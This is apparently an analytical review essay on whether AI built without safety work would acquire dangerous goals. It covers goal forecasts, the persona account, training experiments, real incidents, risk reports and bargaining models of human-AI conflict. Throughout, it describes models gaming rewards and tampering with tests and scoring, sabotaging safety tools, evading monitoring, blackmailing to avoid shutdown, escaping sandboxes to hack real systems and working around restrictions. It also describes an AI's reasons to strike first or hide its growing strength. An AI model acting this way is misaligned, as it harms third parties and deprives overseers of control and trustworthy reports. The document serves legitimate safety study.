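That comparison is now out of date. By 2026 language models can carry out long plans and sometimes work out that they are being tested, so experiments on them are much better evidence than they were. Companies have broadly followed the training method in Cotra's story, with two important differences. The first is that more of the scores now come from automatic checks. Flattery doesn't work on these, but a model may still learn to tamper with a check instead of doing the work. The second is that Magma trained Alex in one giant run, while real companies have released a long series of models, which has given them many chances to notice and correct problems. Cotra chose the single run because it made the argument easier to explain, and never thought it was the most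 likely route.

### Several goals at once

Cotra allows for many possible goals without saying which are most likely. Kokotajlo (2025) estimates their probabilities in *AI Goals Forecast*. The forecast accompanies the *AI 2027* scenario and concerns an imagined system called Agent-3, a language model given extensive further reinforcement learning. Some 200,000 copies do AI research inside the company that built it. Other AI systems do most of the scoring. The company devotes about 95% of its research effort to making its models more capable, but it also trains them to follow a written specification and has a small safety team, so Kokotajlo assumes more safety work than Cotra does.

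Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, each estimated how likely six kinds of goal are to feature prominently in Agent-3's behaviour.

| Kind of goal | What Agent-3 would pursue | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specified | What the specification says, even where its writers meant something else | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| Intended | What the developers meant, even where they wrote something else | 15% | 30% | 40% |
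| Distorted | Some parts of these, or a convenient reading of them | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward | High scores, or whatever would have earned them in training | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Proxies | Things that went along with high scores in training, such as gaining resources | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Other | Anything else, such as a role from science fiction or a moral theory | 50% | 90% | 50% |

The columns add up to more than 100% (260%, 250% and 250%) because several goals can be prominent at once. Each forecaster expects about two and a half of the six goals to be prominent in Agent-3. A dangerous goal could be prominent alongside the intended ones, so Larsen's 30% for intended goals doesn't mean a 30% chance that Agent-3 is safe.

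Kokotajlo is most confident about distorted goals. If the specification requires Agent-3 to act in humanity's best interests, and Agent-3 stops to consider whether its research does so, it finishes fewer tasks. If it decides that humanity needs slower progress and complains, the developers will probably treat the complaint as a bug and keep training. Training therefore favours an Agent-3 that believes its work is good for humanity, whether or not that is true. This differs from the failure Cotra describes because Agent-3 could be sincere.

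The forecasters disagree most about reward as a goal, where Kokotajlo's figure is ten times Larsen's. Cotra argues for it on the grounds that trying to score well is the surest way to do so. Kokotajlo also gives reasons for doubt. Human brains produce reward too, yet few people other than drug addicts live for it. Chasing the score might also beat following the specification too rarely to change Agent-3 before training ends. And a careful safety team could set traps that offer Agent-3 a high score for doing something the specification plainly forbids, though nobody would set them at the commercial baseline.

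Kokotajlo's evidence for proxies is an experiment in which a small network was trained to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the researchers moved it, the network went past the cheese to the corner. Going to the corner had earned the same scores in training as finding the cheese, so the scores couldn't determine which goal the network learned.

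Training can also turn a means into an end. Agent-3 might first gather information and resources because they help it assist people. Working out that reason every time takes computation, so training may gradually remove the reasoning and keep the habit. Agent-3 would then pursue resources and power for their own sake.

All three forecasters also think it at least 80% likely that Agent-3 would pursue different goals in different circumstances. In Kokotajlo's example, Agent-3 follows the specification in the 5% of cases where the instructions are explicit and pursues high scores in the rest. If so, a clear rule against seizing power might prevent a sudden coup, but it would do less to stop Agent-3 from gaining influence slowly, through steps that didn't obviously break the rule.

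Without the safety work, Agent-3 would probably be more likely to pursue proxies or reward, and less likely to pursue the intended goals. The change might be modest, because a company would still train Agent-3 to follow instructions that customers care about, and the safety team was already small. The three forecasters give no figures for this case, and say they are extremely uncertain even about the one they did consider.

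### A character from human writing

Pretraining may give a model more than knowledge, because to predict the next line of a novel or an argument on a web forum, a model has to represent what the people in it believe and want. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model learns to play a huge cast of characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant that users talk to. All three work at Anthropic, which writes in a shorter article on the same idea that human-like behaviour "appears to be the default" and that it wouldn't know how to train an assistant that didn't behave this way.

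On this account, training on an action makes the model more like whatever sort of character would have done it. Suppose a model starts out 90% sure that its character is a conscientious programmer and 10% sure that it is a malicious one. A conscientious programmer hides a security flaw in the code 1% of the time, and a malicious one does so 50% of the time. If training rewards one such flaw and the model updates by Bayes' rule, the probability that its character is malicious becomes

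(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 85%.

The model may then behave maliciously in situations that have nothing to do with code. But if the user had asked for the flaw, perhaps for a security class, both programmers would have written it, and the probability would have stayed at 10%. Training on the same code with the same score can therefore affect the model differently depending on what the user asked for. Marks and colleagues cite experiments in which models generalise in roughly this way, though they think the strict Bayesian version goes somewhat too far.

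This matters for Cotra's argument because a model rewarded for telling a judge something false may learn different things depending on what the falsehood suggests about its character. It might come to see itself as a schemer, or as too deferential to authority. Both are bad, but only a model that sees itself as a schemer is likely to plan to seize power.

Marks and colleagues expect training to reuse these characters, much as evolution turned the same forelimb bones into wings and flippers. A model that can already play a helpful professional needs only small changes to become an assistant, and such a professional would do well in nearly all the conversations that make up the model's later training.

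The most optimistic version of this view is Adrià Garriga-Alonso's post *Alignment will happen by default* (November 2025). The post argues that models learn what is good and bad from pretraining, and that a little more training pushes them towards the good. It also argues that models have only become better at doing what developers intend as reinforcement learning has increased, and that each well-behaved model can help train the next. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Garriga-Alonso left a job in AI safety in December 2025, seeing "no point" in more speculative alignment work. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 5–8%, down from 40–50%, even if alignment makes no further progress.

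Both forecasts include some safety work. Dalrymple assumes that existing safety methods stay in place, and Garriga-Alonso still wants developers to use the obvious methods and watch for signs of trouble.

Readers of Garriga-Alonso's post also disputed how honest the models are. One described a chatbot that invented quotations from a document, each just what the user had hoped to find, and attributed this to training on rewards. Another replied that an invented quotation will naturally look like a real one, so we need not assume the chatbot meant to deceive anyone. It is rarely possible to tell from a single false answer which explanation is right.

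Under the persona account, the character an AI develops without safety work depends on what companies sell. Most customers want a pleasant and competent assistant, and training for that should select a fairly decent character. A company that rewarded a trading system for making profit by any means would be selecting for a character that cheats. Even a pleasant assistant might take on traits of the murderous AIs that are common in human writing, such as HAL 9000, because it is also an AI. Marks and colleagues report that assistants early in post-training sometimes express a desire to take over the world and make paperclips. They favour adding stories about admirable AIs to the training text, but a company with purely commercial motives would do this only if customers noticed the difference.

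A decent character would do little to make a model safe if something else controlled the model. Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities. The model might be a neutral simulator, so that any goals belong to the character. It might instead be an alien agent that plays the character for its own purposes and could stop at any time. In an intermediate case, a simple mechanism switches between characters. If training rewards a chatbot for keeping people talking, for example, the mechanism might select whichever character each user finds hardest to leave. The chatbot would then pursue engagement even though none of its characters had that goal.

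Marks and colleagues don't know which account is right. In their experience, the persona account predicted behaviour as well at the end of 2025 as before, despite a large increase in later training that year. They think far more such training could produce goals that belong to no character, especially on tasks unlike anything in human writing, such as running factories from sensor data. AlphaGo Zero, for example, had no human character to draw on.

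### Whether the character would last

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, agrees that today's language models aren't ruthless but expects an artificial superintelligence (ASI) to be. A system that can found companies or invent new sciences can't be choosing its actions at random, and Byrnes thinks there are only two workable explanations for its success. It might imitate skilled people, in which case it will be about as decent as they are. Or it might search for whatever actions bring about the results it wants, which Byrnes calls consequentialism. Such a search has no built-in moral limits. If the system is given the rule that lying is bad, the easiest way to comply may be to avoid getting caught.

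Byrnes argues that imitation can't take AI far beyond what people already know. On this view, developers will reach superintelligence either by a different method, such as a brain-like system built around reinforcement learning, or by changing language models until they mainly pursue results. Byrnes expects the first but thinks both lead to ruthless AI. Humans also pursue results, but Byrnes thinks evolution gave us social instincts that restrain us. Nobody yet knows how to build an equivalent into a machine, so abandoning today's safety work would hardly change Byrnes's forecast. Byrnes still expected ruthless AI in *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate* (June 2026), unless somebody invents a way to build in such restraint.

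In the comments on the February post, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for thousands of years. To match what humanity has achieved since the Stone Age, they would have to keep deciding which new ideas to learn. If they learned whatever seemed right, their errors would accumulate, so they would have to select ideas that work. Over the centuries, these ideas would replace what the models had learned from humans. For instance, if each round of learning preserved 99% of pretraining's influence, less than 1% would remain after 500 rounds.

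One reader pointed out that people in the same box would also have to select ideas that work, and would still care about each other. A model that had picked up something like our social instincts could use them when deciding what to learn. The 99% figure also assumes a steady loss, and a model that cared about people would have a reason to prevent it, just as other agents have a reason to preserve their goals. But it would have to notice the change in time, and a loss of 1% per round might be hard to detect.

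Byrnes's two explanations are also less separate than the argument requires. People both learn by imitation and pursue results, and so do language models trained with reinforcement learning. The supposed limit on imitation looks weaker than it did in February 2026, because language models have since solved mathematical problems that no one had been able to solve. Byrnes could reply that this success came from rewarding results. If so, the shift Byrnes fears has already begun, and models should become more ruthless as it continues.

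### How the route affects the risk

Garriga-Alonso and Byrnes could both be right about the systems they have in mind. A forecaster therefore has to estimate how likely each route to superintelligence is, as well as how dangerous it would be. Suppose someone thinks there is a 40% chance that a superintelligence will get its goals mainly from human characters, and a 60% chance that it will get them mainly from long training on results. Without safety work, this person puts the chance of dangerous goals at 15% on the first route and 70% on the second. The overall chance is

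0.4 × 15% + 0.6 × 70% = 48%.

With the earlier figures of 60% for getting a good opportunity to take over and 90% for using it, the chance of a hostile takeover is about 26%. The chance would be about 8% if the first route were certain and about 38% if the second were.

Safety work can also affect which route developers take. A company that cared only about performance would have no reason to keep a model close to human writing if training on results worked better. If a lack of safety work raised the chance of the second route from 60% to 80%, the chance of dangerous goals would rise from 48% to 59%, even though neither route had become more dangerous.

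## What experiments and incidents show

Since every leading language model has had safety training, the evidence about models without it is indirect. Researchers can study a base model, which has only been through pretraining, or train several copies of a small model and change one thing each time. They can also look at cases where safety training failed. Much of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells the models it studies.

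### Reading about good and bad AIs

If Marks and colleagues are right that a language model plays characters from human writing, its behavior should depend on how its training text portrays AIs. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this by training small models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) each. The models had the same design and differed only in their training text about AI. One trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers removed most documents that discuss AI or portray sinister non-human minds such as HAL 9000, about 9% of the total. Two more trained on ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, which made up about 1% of their training text. The AIs in one model's invented documents misbehaved, while those in the other's faced similar temptations and behaved well.

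The researchers then described 4,174 situations and asked each model to choose between two actions. The bad action would help an AI achieve almost any goal, for example by letting it avoid shutdown. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the current AI's goals. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, but not the other 1,503.

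| What the model read about AI | Bad choices, situations the documents covered | Bad choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus misbehaving AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Choosing at random would score 50%, so the 45% means that the model that read ordinary text had only a slight preference for behaving well. Extra stories about bad AIs removed that preference only in the situations they covered. The more revealing result is in the second row, where a model that had read almost nothing about AI chose well roughly seven or eight times in ten. It seems to have learned some decency from human writing in general, and what people write about AI seems to undo part of it. Alternatively, the model may just have picked whichever answer sounded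 more respectable.

All four models then had the same further training on conversations, as a commercial model would. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one first trained on ordinary text still chose badly 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one whose initial training included text about well-behaved AIs. The safety examples in the further training mostly taught the models to refuse dangerous or offensive requests. A company at the commercial baseline might well include such examples to avoid scandals, but do nothing about power-seeking. The 34% is therefore a rough guide to how often a model this small would choose badly if such a company trained it.

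After the further training, the model pretrained on extra stories of AI misbehaviour chose badly less often than the one pretrained on ordinary text, so such stories don't always make a model behave worse. Tice and colleagues suggest that a bad habit may be easier to train away if pretraining included many examples of it. They also found that adding examples of good behaviour helped much more than filtering out examples of bad behaviour. When they added the good examples only in the last 1% of pretraining, the trained model chose badly 15% of the time, compared with 13% when the examples were included throughout. Adding them lowered scores on tests of ability by two to four percentage points.

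These models were too weak to carry out a plan, so the experiment measured what they predicted an AI assistant would choose, which may differ from what they would do themselves. Tice and colleagues also left out reinforcement learning on tasks, the stage that Cotra and Byrnes worry about most. We can therefore learn a good deal from the experiment about a model's initial tendencies, but very little about how years of such training would change them.

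Anthropic has given a similar explanation for a fault in its own models, some of which resorted to blackmail in invented workplace scenarios. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company believes the behavior originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. It also says that newer models no longer do this. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its own products, but the experiment by Tice and colleagues makes its explanation plausible. If the explanation is right, a model could learn to behave this way without anyone rewarding it, and would keep doing so unless someone trained it not to.

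### A narrow fault that spreads

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the assistant didn't mention to the user. The model then began to give alarming answers on subjects unrelated to code, such as that AIs should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's. The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for flawed code for a class on computer security, as the persona account would predict.

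No sensible company would deliberately train its models on hidden security flaws, but training sets are enormous, and nobody can be sure what else is in them or what a model will infer from it. GPT-4o had been through safety training, and a small amount of bad data undid part of it. A model from a company that did no safety work would have less safety training to lose, but the company would also be less likely to notice the change, because a customer who wanted code might never ask the model about humanity.

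Most of GPT-4o's answers were still normal, and a model with a secret plan would be unlikely to volunteer a wish to enslave people, so these results don't show that it had one. It may have been playing a villain some of the time. That is less reassuring in a system that can act, because a role-played attack does the same damage as a sincere one. For a superintelligence, the main lesson is that a developer may not be able to predict which traits a piece of training will produce. Tice and colleagues hoped that training their models on text about well-behaved AIs would protect them against this kind of spread, but found that it didn't.

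### Learning to cheat

Ordinary commercial training can unintentionally teach a model to cheat. "Reward hacking" means earning a high score without doing the task, for instance by tampering with a program's tests instead of fixing the program. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Anthropic's researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks that the company had used to develop Claude. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, it also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, though no one had trained or told it to do any of this. When the researchers asked it to work on code from the study itself, it tried about 12% of the time to sabotage the work in a way that would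 make cheating harder to detect.

The researchers then trained the model with human feedback on ordinary conversations. Afterwards it behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, so a company that tested its model only in conversation would have thought the problem was solved.

Three changes did work: preventing the cheating, varying the safety training so that it covered more than conversation, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable for this purpose. With the third change, the model went on cheating, but the wider misconduct largely disappeared, presumably because cheating isn't wrong when it is allowed. Researchers call this inoculation prompting, and Tice and colleagues count it among the best defences against cheating spreading into wider misconduct.

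A company with purely commercial motives would adopt the first of these remedies as far as it could, since customers don't want faked code. It would have less reason to adopt the other two, which address misconduct that customers may never see. In the study, the researchers told the model how to cheat and chose tasks where cheating would be rewarded, so the 12% isn't a forecast for any product.

Anthropic's experience suggests that cheating, at least, arises without help. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company abandoned three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview in February 2026. The model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" in its work, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also learned to add excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about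 a month and flagged more than 10% of them for faults that ranged from opportunities to cheat to being broken.

To see what a model would be like without these checks, Anthropic then trained one of its larger models on 80 real training tasks that models had cheated on or could have cheated on. The resulting model pursued high scores intensely. In simulations, it broke out of its test environment and attacked other computer systems. It also tampered with its own scoring, repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring, and gave advice on biological weapons when that would satisfy its grader. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly when put through the cybersecurity simulations.

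This is some of the best evidence on the no-effort case, because it used real tasks and a capable model, and compared the model with an earlier version of itself. But it probably overstates the danger. All 80 tasks were open to cheating, whereas probably closer to one in ten were in the mix Anthropic actually used, before the company cleaned it up. A company that made no safety effort might fall anywhere between the two, depending on how many faults it fixed to improve its product. Anthropic also benefits from the finding, since it implies that the company's spending on quality control worked.

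A cleaner test of Cotra's argument would train one copy of a pretrained model on human feedback and another on automatically scored tasks, then put both in the same situations. Anthropic's experiment instead varied whether the tasks rewarded cheating, so it suggests that badly scored tasks are dangerous, but not that task training is dangerous in itself. A developer who could write perfect tasks might have little to fear from training on them. But tasks get harder to check as models get better, and by spring 2026 Anthropic was already producing them faster than its systems could vet them.

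### Incidents on the real internet

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into real computer systems during tests. In the best-known case, hundreds of OpenAI agents got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, add that agents under evaluation also used an old wiki to communicate with each other, despite restrictions on doing so. The agents that broke into Hugging Face to learn how they were being graded look much like Cotra's Alex, though we can't tell whether they valued the grade itself or had just taken "pass this test" too seriously.

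Anthropic's models broke into real systems while looking for weaknesses in what should have been a simulated network. The evaluators had told the models they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic first found three break-ins, and later a fourth that its original search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million records of its models at work and found no others as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

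Four cases in 481 million records is about one in 120 million, but that rate is weak evidence about the models' character, because hardly any of those records involved a model with both a reason and an opportunity to attack something real. A test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gives a more useful rate. The institute set Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most powerful models, a similar challenge and deliberately left the internet connected. The model acted outside the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs (21%), and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges that these actions affected real people and organisations. If we treat the runs as independent, the true rate for that test could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%.

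In all of these Anthropic cases, the company or its partners had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. These filters are separate from the model, so its safety training was still in place. The incidents are therefore failures of a safety-trained model, and they suggest that a model without that training would be at least as reckless. This inference is reasonable but not certain, because the model had also been trained to complete tasks, and one with less task training might not have tried so hard to win.

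In a letter to Congress, Anthropic blamed the misconfigured test rather than misaligned goals, but it later walked that statement back, as *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts. In its August statement, Anthropic accepts that the set-up contributed but also identifies two faults in the models: recklessness, since they were willing to do real harm for the sake of a narrow task, and motivated reasoning, since they may have interpreted signs that the systems were real in a way that let them carry on.

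If that is what happened, the models misbehaved in a real situation because they took it for a test. This weakens a common defence of AI models. Sceptics often say that models misbehave in tests because they can tell the situation is invented and play along. That may be true of many tests, but a model that treats anything suspicious as part of a test will behave the same way when the situation is real. The defence works better against the stronger claim that these models seek power, since on this account they were trying to finish an exercise.

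In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed more incidents, some involving American government websites. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required payment or permission, and evaded limits on one of its own tools. Anthropic says the effects were minimal and the actions much less serious than the break-ins. In most cases, Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping.

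A model can do this without any larger ambition if it has a task, meets an obstacle, and gives too little weight to the obstacle's purpose. This is a small-scale version of instrumental convergence, and it appeared in models whose developers had worked hard to prevent it. However, nothing in Anthropic's four categories looks like an attempt to gain lasting control over people, and bypassing an obstacle to save time doesn't show that a model would seek such control.

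Kapoor and Narayanan see the break-ins as mainly a security problem. They think known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and that companies would do more good by spending additional money on control than on alignment. They also point out that the agents were bad at covering their tracks and far from causing serious harm, so the public learned of the problem early. This supports Shah's expectation that AI will fail in small ways first. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. Their admission weakens the assumption that commercial incentives alone would produce competent security, because they were among the more optimistic observers and the companies concerned are among the richest in the industry.

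Their argument is sound for agents that people can contain. It applies less well to a superintelligence, which could find the flaws in whatever contained it. OpenAI has already disclosed that its models used a previously unknown vulnerability to escape a sealed environment. Control then depends on how quickly defenders can improve containment, whereas an AI that wouldn't try to escape would be safe even if its containment were weak.

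### Whether known faults can be repaired

Anthropic has tried to collect subtler failures by simulating workplaces and watching what models do in them. Agents altered records, hid a change to a program, mislabelled a transcript and coached a human who was acting on their behalf. Some seemed to have motives of their own, such as protecting another model. The scenes are artificial, and a researcher who runs enough of them will eventually find something bad. They are practically useful because once developers identify a specific failure, they can measure it and try to train it away.

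Training away measurable failures is becoming much easier. In August 2026 Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents work as alignment researchers on small models with openly available weights. Anthropic reports that the agents significantly reduced all ten failures they worked on, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on tests the agents hadn't seen, in long adversarial conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic says the agents' fixes didn't make the models less capable. Twenty-eight experienced human researchers had up to eight hours each to devise methods for the same tests. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the model's score and a safe one, while the humans closed 20%.

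The comparison slightly favors the agents, since they could try one method after another and eight hours is a short time for research. The result is still impressive, and it changes what "no safety effort" would mean in practice. If an AI can remove a fault cheaply without making the product worse, a company may have it do so for commercial reasons alone, or just because the tools are available. An AI developed with only commercial aims in 2028 might then be safer than one developed that way in 2024.

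All ten failures were already measurable, so the agents could see a score and lower it. Doing so might remove a bad intention or only the signs of it. The agents' success on unfamiliar tests is evidence that they did more than teach the models to pass particular tests. But even the larger model, 4.7 times the size of the smaller one, is still small, and none of the tests gave it an opportunity to take over the world.

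### Why the risk from current models looks low

In August 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of the danger from its own models and, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic argues in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm, and that severe misalignment it has failed to notice is very unlikely. It is less sure about its training methods, and calls it only "somewhat unlikely" that they produced severe and pervasive misalignment that it has missed. It lists weaknesses in its own argument, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it thinks and that their tendencies could change suddenly as they grow.

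METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, checked the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because safeguards or alignment training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing material that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

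METR's review was fairly light. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and METR didn't change its conclusions. A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had also accepted a low risk estimate for the older models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, partly because of their limited abilities.

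For a forecast about superintelligence, the reason matters much more than the rating. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model has goals that would lead it to seize power if it could, and a 0.1% chance that it could succeed. The risk is

0.3 × 0.1% = 0.03%,

which anyone would call low. Now give a successor the same goals and a 60% chance of success. The risk is

0.3 × 60% = 18%,

or 600 times as high, although the model's goals are no worse. A superintelligence is by definition a system without the limitation that reassured METR. So a forecaster can't treat "current models pose a low risk" as evidence that the first figure in this sum, the 30%, is small.

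Safety tests could supply that evidence, but people have good reason not to trust them very far. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether stronger AI systems would try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has improved the model or only taught it to do well on the tests. Cotra made the same point about Alex in 2022, when the problem was still hypothetical.

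## Whether different goals lead to conflict or coexistence

Even if the tests miss something and a superintelligence has goals that conflict with ours, it might choose not to fight. People with conflicting goals work together and live in the same countries, and rival states are usually at peace, because fighting uses up resources and a deal can leave both sides better off.

### Why rivals usually make a deal

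In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) points out that even the winner of a war would have done better to get the same result without fighting. Saying that each side expected to gain therefore isn't enough to explain a war. We also have to explain why the two sides didn't agree on a settlement beforehand.

Suppose humans and an AI are in dispute over resources worth 1 in total. The AI would win a war with probability 0.9, and fighting would cost the AI 0.05 and humans 0.10. The expected value of war is then

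AI: 0.9 × 1 − 0.05 = 0.85

Humans: 0.1 × 1 − 0.10 = 0.

Both sides prefer any deal that gives the AI between 0.85 and 1.00 to war, though at either end one side is indifferent. If they settle on 0.92, for example, the AI does better than war by 0.07 and humans by 0.08. The range is 0.15 wide, which equals the two sides' combined loss from war, so a deal both would accept exists whenever war causes any loss.

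This assumes that each side values a share of the resources in proportion to its size. An AI that valued only complete control would turn down a share of 0.92. Fearon thinks disputes between states are rarely all-or-nothing, because one state can usually compensate another with something else, but an AI with a single goal might be harder to compensate.

Even a peaceful deal could be bad for humans. They get at most 15% in this example, and if the AI's share included control of every government, the deal would be a nonviolent seizure of power.

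### Hidden strength

Fearon finds two main reasons why rational rivals might fail to agree. One is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has a motive to lie about them.

Suppose the AI knows it has a 0.9 chance of winning, but humans believe the chance is 0.5. The AI will refuse any share below 0.85. Humans think that war would give them 0.5 − 0.10 = 0.40, so they won't let the AI have more than 0.60, and no deal is possible. The AI could try to prove its strength by revealing a flaw in the army's computers, but then the army would fix the flaw. It could also just claim to be strong, but a weak AI would claim the same.

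Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's bargaining model of war to AIs with roughly human abilities. It argues that humans and AIs would probably find it harder than states do to agree on each side's chance of winning. There has never been a war between humans and AIs to learn from, and nobody knows how to convert an AI's score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of victory. People who see AI as a tool might even think they were certain to win and see no reason to bargain. A superintelligence would probably estimate the odds better than we could, but its estimate wouldn't lead to a deal unless we believed it.

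### Promises that a stronger AI could break

The other reason is that one side may be unable to commit to keeping a deal. Suppose the AI's chance of winning is 0.5 now, but everyone knows it will rise to 0.99, and the costs of war are as before. Fighting now is worth 0.40 to humans. Later, the AI could expect 0.99 − 0.05 = 0.94 from fighting, so it wouldn't leave humans more than 0.06. Humans therefore expect more from fighting now than from any deal they could get later.

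A permanent equal split would give each side 0.50, which is better than war now for both of them, since the AI would expect only 0.45 from fighting. But the AI would have no reason to honour the split once it could win almost every time. It might try to buy time by giving humans everything until then. If the period before the AI becomes strong accounts for a fraction w of the total value at stake, the most that humans could get from peace is

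w × 1 + (1 − w) × 0.06.

This is less than 0.40 whenever w is below about 36%. If the AI will be strong within a few years and the whole future is at stake, w is far below 36%, so even total generosity now wouldn't be enough.

The AI can work this out too, which gives it a reason to strike first or to hide how fast it is improving. Goldstein cites Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as a case of one state acting before another could grow stronger, and notes that AI abilities may grow faster and less predictably than any state's.

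Sometimes the deal itself would shift the balance of power. Powell (2006) finds the same mechanism in preventive wars, pre-emptive attacks and disputes over things that affect future bargaining power. An off-switch affects future bargaining power because an AI that accepts one is less able to resist the next demand, and people who give one up may never get it back.

An AI might be better than a state at making promises that others can trust. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) suggests that advanced AIs might bargain with each other using credible commitments that humans can't make. Two AIs could perhaps inspect each other's code. But people can't yet reliably determine a model's goals from its internal workings, so they would have to trust what that AI, or another one, told them about those goals.

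The case for fighting early also assumes that humanity acts as a single player and sees the shift coming. But the companies and governments that profit from an AI would be reluctant to attack it, and many people wouldn't believe it was dangerous. A preventive war is therefore less likely than the model suggests, but the AI's chance of winning would keep rising while humans waited.

Goldstein doesn't apply the model to AIs vastly stronger than humans, because fighting harms the stronger side less as the gap in power grows. If such an AI has a 0.999 chance of winning and fighting would set it back by 0.0001 of what is at stake, it won't accept a share smaller than 0.9989. A deal is still possible, but humans would get at most about a thousandth.

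### Legal rights for AI

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose using law to change the incentives. Companies now own the AI systems they make. A company that finds its AI pursuing the wrong goals will want to switch it off or retrain it, and the AI has reason to resist. The paper models the choice with illustrative payoffs.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
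|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Humans and the AI each do better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets a payoff of 1,000 when it could have had 3,000. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects to be shut down. A right not to be deleted doesn't help much either. Humans would lose about as much from it as the AI would gain, so the AI would expect them to withdraw it when it became inconvenient.

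Salib and Goldstein argue for giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, which corporations already have. An AI could then design a vaccine in exchange for computing time. Each trade makes both sides a little better off, and they can keep trading. If a trade is worth 3 units to each side, then after 1,667 trades each has gained 5,001, more than it could have won by attacking. As evidence that trade promotes peace, Salib and Goldstein cite Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims, which have less religious conflict today.

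Whether trading beats attacking also depends on how much the AI discounts future gains. Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting and say that including it would generally just mean more trades are needed for trading to come out ahead. But if each trade is worth 0.1% less to the AI than the one before, an endless series of them is worth only 3 / 0.001 = 3,000, and attacking is worth more however long the trading lasts. The model also treats the prize for victory as fixed while the gains from trade accumulate, but an AI that had won could use what it captured to produce more wealth.

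Trust remains a problem even if trade is worth more than victory. Each side does best to trade if it expects the other to trade, and to attack if it expects an attack. If long-run trade is worth 6,000 and the other payoffs are unchanged, trading is the better choice only if the chance that the other side attacks is below 50%. Salib and Goldstein recognise this problem, and think granting AIs the rights would help by showing that humans mean to cooperate.

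Rights would also let an AI get rich, and it could use the money to become powerful enough to easily win a conflict with humans. Salib and Goldstein would therefore forbid it to invest in weapons or political influence, or to improve itself without human oversight. They also wouldn't give it a general right to privacy or to copy itself. Fines could deter an AI that had property to lose. But people would have to keep enforcing these rules as the AI became more capable than they are.

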